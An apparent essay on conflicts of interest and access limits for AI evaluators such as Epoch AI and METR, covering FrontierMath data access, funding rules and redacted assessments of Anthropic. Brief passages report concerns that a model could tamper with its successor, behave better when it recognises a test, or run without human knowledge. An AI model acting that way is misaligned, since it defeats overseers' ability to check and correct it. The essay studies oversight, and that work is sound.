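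The check does rule out wholesale memorisation. A model that could recall the solutions OpenAI has would have solved nearly all of those problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro failed 114 of the 237 in Tiers 1–3 and 21 of the 28 in Tier 4.

It can't rule out a smaller advantage, and some kinds would not show up in it at all. If OpenAI used FrontierMath to choose between training methods, the better method would probably raise scores on both groups of problems. The model would really be better at mathematics, but OpenAI would have had help that its competitors couldn't get.

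The held-out set for Tiers 1–3 also gives incomplete protection, because OpenAI has the problem statements and could pay mathematicians to solve them. Tier 4 is better protected, since Epoch AI withholds the statements as well as the solutions. But to test a model, Epoch AI still has to send the problems to whichever company hosts it, and it ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on OpenAI's ChatGPT website. For one DeepSeek model, it avoided sending problems to the developer by using another company's servers. This was possible because DeepSeek had released the model's weights, which OpenAI does not do for its best models.

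### The 2026 audit

Epoch AI originally had experts review a random sample of FrontierMath problems a second time, and estimated that about 1 in 20 problems contained errors. In May 2026, a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid.

The final error rate was even higher, at 42% of the problems, and Epoch AI released a corrected second version on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records 123 corrections and five removals in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrections and seven removals in Tier 4. That left 338 problems, 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4.

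Scores rose across the board, but the ranking of models stayed much the same, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The rise is unsurprising, because a model gets no credit for a correct answer when the answer key is wrong. People who used FrontierMath to compare models were therefore not badly misled, but those who took the scores as a measure of AI's mathematical ability underestimated it.

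The audit also bears on memorisation. A model that had learned OpenAI's copy of the answers would have learned the mistakes too, and lost points when Epoch AI corrected them. The rise in every model's score is some evidence that this didn't happen on a large scale, although a net gain could hide a few losses. Checking the corrected problems one by one would be a stronger test. It would be hard to explain innocently if an OpenAI model had often given the old key's wrong answers and other companies' models had not.

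However, the errors make it harder to interpret the earlier comparison of held-out and shared problems. If faulty problems were more common in one group, that alone could have produced some of the gap.

The project's page still listed OpenAI as a supporter during the review, and OpenAI kept exclusive access to part of the corrected benchmark. There is no sign that the corrections favoured the company. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on the new version, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

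A smaller correction in January 2026 shows how OpenAI's funding can cast doubt on routine maintenance. Epoch AI fixed two faulty Tier 4 problems, and only OpenAI models gained credit, probably because OpenAI had the strongest mathematical models at the time. Epoch AI had re-graded the existing answers to one problem and, for the other, re-run every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. It published these rules, so readers can see that they did not single out OpenAI.

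By September 2026 Tier 4 was nearly solved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for the company's new model, which amounts to all but one of the 41 remaining unpublished problems. This is better evidence that OpenAI's results are genuine than the earlier comparisons were. Epoch AI removed only seven problems from the tier, so at least 13 of the 20 it had held out remain, and GPT-6 Astra missed at most one of them. Unless those problems leaked, the model must have been able to solve them.

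### What Epoch AI changed

In January 2025 Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they agreed to take part, and to make the same information public. It now routinely states in its reports on FrontierMath scores how many problems and solutions OpenAI has. The calculations above would have been impossible without those numbers.

Unlike METR, Epoch AI kept taking developers' money, but it became more open about the terms. In 2025, xAI paid it to test the Grok 4 model and also provided computing credits. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* disclosed the payment and stated that Epoch AI had full editorial control. Epoch AI signed no non-disclosure agreement and said it would publish the results whatever they were.

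Epoch AI also changed the ownership arrangement for its next mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it alone owns. The benchmark consists of questions that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. The first 14 appeared in January 2026, and Epoch AI's announcement, *FrontierMath*, began by naming the funder, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences.

Nobody has solved these problems, so Epoch AI has no solutions to share. It sells access to the verifiers that check proposed solutions, and has committed to offering that access on uniform terms and never exclusively. If a verifier accepts a solution, the buyer must tell Epoch AI and the mathematician who contributed the problem, and all three have the right to publish it. A developer therefore can't use the verifiers to make a discovery and keep it secret without breaking the agreement.

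Access is still unequal, even though the terms are the same for everyone. When the full benchmark came out in July 2026, OpenAI was the only organisation that had bought the verifiers, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. OpenAI can check as many attempts as it likes, while anyone who hasn't paid has to email a solution to Epoch AI and wait. The fees help pay the mathematicians, which is the benchmark's main cost, so Epoch AI still has some reason to keep OpenAI happy. But any competitor can now buy what OpenAI has, and the public knew about the sale from launch day.

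A newer benchmark removes even this advantage. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) consists of 68 unsolved problems selected from a public website of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that checks every step of a proof. Buzzard had called for something similar in 2025, arguing that guessing a number isn't doing mathematics and that people should take notice of AI proofs only if they are formal. The problems are available to every developer, and each model gets a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved almost all of Tier 4, scored 3%.

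## Who may pay, own shares or move jobs: conflict-of-interest rules compared

Epoch AI has continued to take money from AI developers since the FrontierMath affair. METR refuses such money, while Apollo Research thinks developers should pay the people who test them. All three want readers to trust their findings, but they disagree about how payment affects an evaluator and whether the alternatives are any better.

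Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) makes the case for charging. Transluce has its own independence policy and has also applied AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025.

| Organisation | Rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| METR | No money from AI companies, and no donations made by employees of the leading ones or at their direction | Free tokens; donations from former employees and from investors in AI |
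| AVERI | No cash from developers | API credits, which are free use of a developer's models; donations from developers' employees |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees that never depend on the results; no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates | Repeat business; investors who own shares in those companies |
| Epoch AI | Commissions case by case, with editorial independence as one consideration; larger funders listed publicly | The size of developers' fees; its own AI and chip stocks |
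| Transluce, under AEF-1 | No control by the developer under test; disclosure of potential conflicts | Recent jobs and job offers, which the checklist's employment question does not cover |

### Refusing developers' money or charging for the work

METR says independent funding lets it pursue the research it finds most promising and helps keep that research accurate. A developer that paid a large share of METR's bills could influence it by threatening to stop paying, and might not even need to make the threat. The ban on employees' donations stops a company from getting round the main rule by passing money through its staff. Many employees also own shares in their company. Former employees may own just as many, but METR's wording doesn't mention them.

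AVERI refuses money from the companies but accepts donations from some of their staff. An employee who gives to AVERI may well be worried about what their employer is building, and AVERI would lose some knowledgeable supporters if it turned them away. But outsiders can see who a donor works for without knowing why they gave.

Apollo Research argues that evaluators should earn a fair price for their work, as they do in older industries. It generally asks for market rates "until the ecosystem has reached an ideal state" in which other ways of paying may be better. It won't accept a fee that depends on the outcome. The ban on separate grants and investments also matters because, without it, a company could pay an ordinary fee for an evaluation and then reward the evaluator with a much larger grant. Apollo Research also keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off the evaluation of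 that company.

None of these rules removes an evaluator's hope of being hired again. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares today's AI evaluations with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Many securities backed by risky mortgages ended up with top ratings. An AI developer can shop around for evaluators in the same way, even if every contract it signs has a fixed fee.

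Apollo Research's rules are also older than its move to a for-profit company with outside investors. They bar investment from the companies it evaluates, but don't mention a venture fund that owns part of both Apollo Research and a developer. If a developer also became a large customer for Apollo Research's monitoring software, the evaluator would have far more to lose from an unwelcome report than the fee for one evaluation. To prevent similar conflicts, American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. The AI Evaluator Forum, in its 2026 letter on embedded evaluators, asked that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Kalkar and colleagues want to stop AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they test.

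Epoch AI decides case by case whether to accept a commission. It considers, among other things, whether the partner makes important decisions about AI, whether the work will be public and whether Epoch AI will have full editorial independence. Its list of engagements covers four developers, counting a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024. One of its 2026 engagements with OpenAI was an audit of FrontierMath's data, so OpenAI was involved in checking a benchmark it had commissioned.

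Epoch AI's list discloses much more about donors than about clients. It shows that one man gave $100,000 in 2023, for example, but not how much OpenAI paid. Epoch AI may also leave out engagements worth less than $30,000, though the missing fees are the larger omission. It could fix that by publishing them, or at least the share of its income that comes from each developer.

Epoch AI says it holds AI and chip stocks as part of a diversified portfolio that will gain value in the scenarios "when our work matters most". This is a reasonable way to manage savings, because if AI advances unexpectedly fast, chip shares will probably rise just as Epoch AI needs to hire. But investors read its forecasts, so publishing a finding that AI spending is about to slow could reduce the value of its own savings. Epoch AI can't recuse itself from its own forecasts the way a researcher who owns shares can from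 a project. The conflict may be tiny, but readers can't judge its size without knowing what Epoch AI holds.

### What free tokens are worth

METR and AVERI both refuse cash from AI developers but accept free use of the developers' models. Cash and free use are easy to tell apart in an organisation's accounts, but free use still saves the organisation money it would otherwise have to spend.

Some of this is unavoidable, because testing a model requires running it, and a developer that provides tokens for a test covers part of the cost of its own evaluation. But METR also uses free tokens for research and engineering, so developers subsidise some of its general work.

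A developer can also withdraw the credits it gives an evaluator. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, classify evaluations partly by who controls the resources behind them. They count a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers, and a provider's credits as only partly so. In twelve African evaluation projects, they found that researchers who designed the tests but didn't control the resources never had more than partial independence. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their definition of independence already includes being able to test a model harshly without risking the resources. Still, the right question to ask about METR is how much of its work would stop if developers stopped providing tokens.

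How much METR depends on any one developer probably varies with the kind of work. Several developers give METR tokens, so if one of them stopped, METR could do much of its engineering with another's models, but only Anthropic can provide an unreleased Claude model to test.

Donors can pay for some of the tokens instead. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for its compute budget. METR might not be able to buy everything it now gets for free, but it could publish the market value of its free tokens each year. Readers would then know how large a gift "no funding from AI companies" leaves out.

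### What medicine shows about sponsors

Researchers have studied the effect of sponsors in medicine for decades. Bak-Coleman argued that nobody would accept such close ties in other industries, and one of the sources he linked to was a review by Cochrane, a network that summarises medical research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, covered 75 papers that had compared company-sponsored drug and medical-device studies with studies that had no company sponsor.

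Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies reached favourable conclusions, about two-thirds of the sponsored ones would have done so. The estimate for findings about harm was too imprecise to be useful (0.64 to 2.93).

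The usual checks of a study's quality did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies scored about as well as the others on most of these checks, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received the treatment). Sponsors may therefore influence results through choices the checks miss, such as comparing a drug with a weak alternative or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished.

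Selective publication could distort AI evaluations even if every evaluator were honest. Suppose five of ten tests go badly for the developers. If the developers allow all five good results to be published but only two of the bad ones, the public sees five good results out of seven. A right to publish whatever the result therefore protects readers better than a promise that the fee won't depend on the outcome. Epoch AI had that right when it tested Grok 4.

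The comparison with medicine has limits. The review was observational, and companies may choose to test the drugs most likely to work. Drug companies also often design the trials they pay for, while METR and Apollo Research design many of their own tests. It is usually clear which result a drug company wants, but an AI developer may be pleased that a test shows its model is powerful and displeased that the same test shows it is dangerous.

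The medical evidence applies most directly to commissions like those of Apollo Research and Epoch AI. It supports a general suspicion of company-funded research, but can't show how large the effect is in AI. It is even less informative about a charity whose donors own shares in the company.

### Donors who have invested in AI companies

According to Epoch AI's list, Coefficient Giving has granted it about $47.8 million since 2022. Other donations with published amounts come to about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving provided roughly 96% of the total. That total excludes commissions, small gifts and a grant from Schmidt Sciences whose amount Epoch AI doesn't give. Epoch AI could lose any one of its commercial clients and carry on much as before, but it would struggle to survive without Coefficient Giving.

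The main donors to Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, are the married couple Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, trains AI models. Anthropic also named him as an investor when it announced a $124 million funding round in 2021. Jaan Tallinn led that round, and Eric Schmidt also invested. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund and has given Epoch AI $600,000 directly. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences both support METR and Epoch AI.

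METR does not name Coefficient Giving among its donors. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, reports that METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and that METR has since deliberately widened its funding. METR's donor list ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds, which mix money from several donors, so some of Coefficient Giving's money could reach it indirectly. Even with wider funding, METR has donors linked to an investor in an AI developer. It thanks individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that Anthropic listed among the investors in its September 2025 funding round.

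Bak-Coleman doubts that putting a charity between an investor and an evaluator removes the investor's influence. In a well-known precedent from tobacco, the World Health Organization refused in 2017 to work with the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World because its money came from the cigarette company Philip Morris International. But that tie was more direct, because a tobacco company was funding research on smoking itself, while Moskovitz and Tuna are individuals whose foundation makes grants in many fields.

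Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some of the billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and links to a Forbes article about a couple giving away a Facebook fortune. Investors who give away their shares no longer stand to get richer from a flattering report, but the charity that receives the shares will have more to give away if the company does well. An evaluator that depends on the charity would then have a small interest in the company's success. Selling the shares and giving the charity the cash avoids this, so it is the better remedy for the evaluator, though it could leave the charity with less money if the shares go on rising.

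Another reply is that these donors fund evaluators because they are worried about AI, so they are unlikely to pay for a cover-up. This is plausible, since some of them have spent years warning about the technology and might prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one. But that preference could also bias the evaluator, so a sceptical reader should look for exaggerated danger as well as leniency towards Anthropic.

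The chance of influence also depends on the kind of work. A computer checks the answers to FrontierMath, so a donor's preferences could hardly change a model's score. A donor could more easily influence METR's judgements about whether a company's risks are acceptable, or a research group's choice of what to study. Of Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch AI, about $3.4 million was for named purposes, including $2.74 million to track data centres. The rest was general support, which gives the donor less say over particular projects, although Epoch AI will still have some idea of what work the donor is likely to keep funding.

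Nobody has shown that donors' shareholdings changed a finding by Epoch AI or METR, though Bak-Coleman's objection doesn't depend on that. Donors could partly answer the objection by publishing their stakes in developers, and evaluators could list them beside each donor's name.

### Going through AEF-1

AEF-1 is the Forum's attempt to set rules for independence that an evaluator can check. It has conditions and a checklist that evaluators fill in for each evaluation. Members of the field wrote it for themselves. Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, was its first author, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that METR staff contributed. Bak-Coleman compared the standard with the rules of medical journals and found what he called glaring loopholes.

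**Control.** Section 2.2 requires that the developer under test has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Bak-Coleman objects that the clause doesn't bar control by a competitor, so OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator that was assessing Anthropic. The clause does leave this gap, and a competitor's influence could make an assessment too harsh. The rules for American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines do cover competitors. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may discuss the relevant recommendations but can't vote on them.

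Bak-Coleman's example is less serious than the gap itself. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman accepts that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still owns the shares, section 2.4 of AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them.

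**Pay.** The AI Evaluator Forum's 2026 letter rules out any payment or reward that depends on the findings, and calls for funding arrangements that give evaluators confidence they will still have money after an unflattering report. Apollo Research's fees meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet for any evaluator that a developer hires directly, because the developer can decline to rehire it without giving a reason.

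AEF-1 is strict about shares. According to Kalkar and colleagues, people should take no part in evaluating a company if they directly own shares in it or an immediate family member does. Medical journals usually ask authors only to disclose their shares. Bak-Coleman argues that the standard is still too soft on family and friends, and gives an invented example. A man leaves an AI company to found an evaluation organisation and gives his shares in the company to his sister, who still works there. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a well-paid job. Bak-Coleman says that no specific question on the checklist would catch any of this.

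The story is a fair test of the checklist, but AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. An evaluator who took that seriously would have to mention the sister, the father and the job. However, people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it, so they may overlook the general requirement.

**Employment.** One question on the checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. This is the weakest clause, because someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it can answer no. The journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before submission.

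Bak-Coleman gives three examples of this gap. One researcher consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o. Another left OpenAI for METR, then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. The third was in talks with Anthropic about a job while working on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR still answered no to the question about simultaneous employment.

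The job talks are the most worrying of the three. A former employee may feel loyal to the company or may have left in disgust, but someone who hopes to be hired has an obvious reason to please it. This conflict is also the easiest to avoid, because the evaluator can work on something else until the talks end. Still, Bak-Coleman's source for the case is METR's own disclosures, which told readers about the conflict even though the checklist did not catch it.

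METR's "reasonable person" test would have caught it too. The test is whether an outsider who knew about a conflict would trust the findings less. In the wording that Bak-Coleman quotes, staff must also describe how the people concerned contributed, which is useful because it matters whether the job candidate checked some software or wrote the conclusions. The test's great advantage over a checklist is that it can catch conflicts nobody thought of in advance. But METR's staff have to imagine the outsider, and people are not very good at guessing how their friendships look to strangers. An outside panel could apply the same test with more authority. The test also covers only the people working on an assessment, so it doesn't apply to METR's donors or its free tokens unless METR extends it.

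Bak-Coleman is right about jobs, and the Forum could fix most of the problem by asking two more questions, one about work in the past four years and one about current job talks. Neither would stop former employees from testing models, so the field would keep their expertise. A stricter rule would copy American accounting law, which bars a firm from auditing a company whose finance chief worked on that audit within the previous year. A similar waiting period would reduce the temptation to treat an evaluation as a job interview. It would also make jobs at evaluators less attractive, because people in the field often move between employers.

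Pay affects this temptation as well. METR advertises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI labs, so its staff don't need to leave for a better salary. But developers can also offer valuable shares, which METR can't.

Bak-Coleman criticizes AEF-1 for letting donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, a stricter standard than the medical rules he cites. Journals make authors name their funders, but they don't normally ask what the people behind a charitable foundation own. Requiring donors to disclose these stakes may still be a good idea in a field where a handful of investors fund so much of the research.

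### Changing who pays

Disclosing a conflict does not remove it. Several proposals would remove it by having developers pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on the company it is testing. The proposals differ mainly in whether developers must pay and who chooses the evaluator.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes the mildest version. Leading developers would pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start. The fund would be quick to set up and would give evaluators steadier income than philanthropy does. But contributions would be voluntary, so companies could stop making them, and they might all want to after a report that embarrassed the whole industry.

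Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts, shows how much independence a voluntary arrangement can provide. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, and a member's contract can't end without the consent of separate trustees, so Meta can't easily punish a member for a particular decision. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the Board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

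In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Assignment would stop developers from looking for a lenient evaluator, the problem that undermined credit ratings. But the fees would be opt-in, so a developer that disliked its auditor's report might leave, which would give the clearinghouse a reason to keep its members happy.

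Kalkar and colleagues would make the fees compulsory. A fund administrator would collect the money, choose a qualified evaluator and pay it. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the administrator. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto that work. The proposal would remove more of a developer's leverage than the other two. Kalkar and colleagues work at organisations in the evaluation business, which might gain from the proposal, though this doesn't affect whether their argument is sound.

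Their main precedent, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, supports only half of the plan. The board supervises the auditors of American public companies and is funded by compulsory fees on those companies, but the companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is a better precedent for assigning reviewers, because it can appoint an expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay.

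Assigning evaluators would also be harder in AI than in accounting, because strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink an already small pool of qualified people. A developer might share less with an evaluator it hadn't chosen, unless the law gave the evaluator a right to the information it needed. People would also have a reason to influence the administrator, since whoever controlled it could decide who tested every leading model.

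Existing laws don't go that far. Kalkar and colleagues report that California passed a scheme in September 2026 for designating independent evaluators, but doesn't require developers to use one. Illinois will require large developers to have annual outside audits from 2028. That will create a good deal of paid work for evaluators, who will have a stronger reason to please developers if developers can choose their own auditors.

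Governments could pay for the work, and already pay for some of it. The UK's AI Security Institute helps fund METR, and Epoch AI has advised the British government and the EU AI Office. Public money replaces dependence on developers with dependence on politicians, who may want their country's AI companies to succeed or may cut the budget after an election. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made American agencies less able to resist political pressure. Kalkar and colleagues also mention salary caps, which would make it harder for a public body to hire people developers also want.

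Most of these schemes would pay for audits of particular AI systems and would do little for an organisation that tracks data centres or forecasts progress. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is a closer model for Epoch AI. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry fund it jointly, and separate committees oversee the research and review the results independently of the sponsors. Epoch AI would have to accept regular money from developers to copy this arrangement, but they would have less control over its work than a client has over commissioned research. Epoch AI would also no longer depend on Coefficient Giving for nearly all of its donations.

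## What access to a developer's unreleased models costs

An evaluator that refuses developers' money, as METR does, can still depend on developers for information. To get it, METR's staff have to keep developers' secrets and let developers remove information from what METR publishes. A developer that dislikes the result can also refuse to give METR access again.

### What public models and documents leave out

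Outside evaluators used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argued that such tests miss a lot. A developer's staff may use a new model long before the public can, and a model with the wrong goals could do damage in that time, for instance by tampering with its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere it runs. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo Research cited a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which the problem arose too early in development for tests of the finished model to have caught it.

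Apollo Research sells evaluations, so it would benefit if companies accepted this argument. But METR, which charges developers nothing, has argued the same.

Documents have gaps too, because AI companies choose what to include. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that details about the technology and its risks have come mainly from these companies. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version of the same report, which was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one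 of the indicators in the private version.

The public statement wasn't false, but readers couldn't tell from it how close Anthropic was to the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets this threshold when its models are improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason.

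Outsiders also see new models late or never. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that someone who looks only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument is hard to maintain given the unreleased models' scores. Anyone who tracks AI through public releases, as Epoch AI largely does, will notice a change in pace only after it has happened.

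### What a promise of confidentiality covers

In 2025, Sevilla worried that non-disclosure agreements would keep Epoch AI from sharing what it learned, but Epoch AI has since tested some models before release. Secrecy can be a small problem for a benchmark score, because the score can come out on the same day as the model. It is a much larger problem when staff learn things that the developer never plans to publish.

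To keep such secrets, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Staff may repeat a published result about a developer, but outside official communication they should avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no developer has a model close to having a certain ability. They also shouldn't confirm that METR lacks access to a model, since someone who asked about enough models could work out which one it has. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

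METR warns about slips such as forecasting on public prediction markets when staff may have inside knowledge. This problem would be hard to avoid at Epoch AI, where forecasting is part of the job. If a forecaster has privately seen an unreleased model's scores, using them in a forecast may reveal confidential information, but ignoring them means publishing a number the forecaster doesn't believe.

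An organisation could keep the people who see secrets apart from the people who forecast. METR does something similar in its evaluations, where only the researchers working on a model can see its outputs. But then fewer colleagues can check the work. Cotra, who is on METR's technical staff, wrote at length about its November assessment of Anthropic without having seen the unredacted version.

A nonprofit that holds a developer's secrets also has to guard them, and it has much more for attackers to steal than one that works from public data. In August METR (2026) described two attacks from earlier in the year. In March someone stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill in credits. In May attackers probed METR's public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it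 treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

### The right to publish

METR used to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval. In 2025, it removed several things from its public report on OpenAI's GPT-5. Sato, a member of METR's staff, listed them in a comment on LessWrong: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato wrote that none of this had affected METR's conclusions.

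The terms have changed since then, but not consistently in one direction. In May 2026 METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. In October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older, stricter kind of agreement. METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research followed in November.

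| | Four companies, May 2026 | Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over publication | No right to approve the report, but each company could withdraw before approving the use of its information | Anthropic could veto the review | METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk |
| What a company could remove | Any non-public information about itself | Any part of the review | Any non-public information |
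| What METR told readers about removals | Only those it judged highly relevant to its conclusions | That there were none | That there were many, and where its findings depended on them |
| Result | Some supporting details disappeared without individual notice | Minor changes of wording and method, none to the conclusions | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October review shows that a developer with a veto may not use it. But evaluators who know about a veto may write more cautiously from the start, and readers can't tell from the finished review whether they did. Jurkovic and colleagues also had only one source, Anthropic's internal risk report, so Anthropic had less to object to than it would in a wider investigation.

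For the May report, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and the model's raw reasoning, along with private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided which of its non-public information METR could use. METR called this a meaningful improvement on its earlier arrangements, but said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

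The main reason for caution is that a company could read its private report, dislike it and withdraw without METR telling the public. Readers know that four companies stayed, but can't tell whether another one started and left. Drug companies create the same problem when they leave disappointing trials unpublished. METR allowed silent withdrawal because it wanted companies to join a process that none of them had tried before, and it may have been right that fewer would have joined otherwise.

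METR also acknowledged how much it depends on good relations with the companies. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Leaving out a weak and irrelevant claim is ordinary good practice, but METR doesn't discuss whether it would have left out an equally weak claim that flattered a company. The missing comparisons are probably a greater loss to the public. A legislator or a customer may want to know which of the four companies has the worst controls, and a company that came last would have a strong reason to improve. METR stands by its conclusions despite these compromises, which it published itself, so a sceptical reader at least knows what to check.

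### The November assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR more information in the autumn than any company had given it before. Over eleven weeks METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, figures on computing power and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was helping its staff. It also interviewed about 15 employees. According to Brinsa, METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

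Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusions and say when a finding depended significantly on something it couldn't show. It added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could not always explain what was missing, because sometimes a clear description would have revealed the information Anthropic wanted removed.

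The redactions affect how much a reader should believe the headline result. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main analysis of that index gives a speed-up of 1.9 times, but other analyses of the same data give between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

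Someone with only the public evidence could therefore reasonably believe that the acceleration is modest. METR's judgement that the figure is around two rests partly on data that nobody outside the two organisations can examine. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the confidential details might help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended them on the same grounds but conceded that they make METR's work harder to check. The concern about competitors is serious, particularly for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly. Yet the redactions could do a lot of harm even if they hid nothing embarrassing, because the best evidence about why research has sped up is also likely to help rivals speed up theirs. A company that honestly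 removes whatever would help its rivals will therefore remove much of what readers need.

A company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could give the same reason. But METR saw the material before Anthropic removed it, and says it has described every redaction that was important to its conclusions. This protects readers as long as METR is honest and a good judge of what is important.

It wasn't obvious which result Anthropic would have preferred. Chan and Huamani reported that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its research is accelerating. But the same finding could bring stricter regulation.

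In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), writing that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not share the omitted information even with the committee. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

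In a letter of reply sent the same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a copy on a confidential basis by December 11. Byrne argued that a good reason to keep information from the public is not necessarily a reason to keep it from a committee that can read it in private. That seems right in principle. Competitors learn nothing from a document that stays private, and the committee could bring in its own experts to check METR's reasoning. Anthropic could reply that politicians and their staff are more likely to leak the document than METR, which has six levels of confidentiality, but it does not make that argument in its letter.

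### Embedded evaluators

The November assessment began before Anthropic announced a more ambitious arrangement. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every leading developer to give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that employees have. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks.

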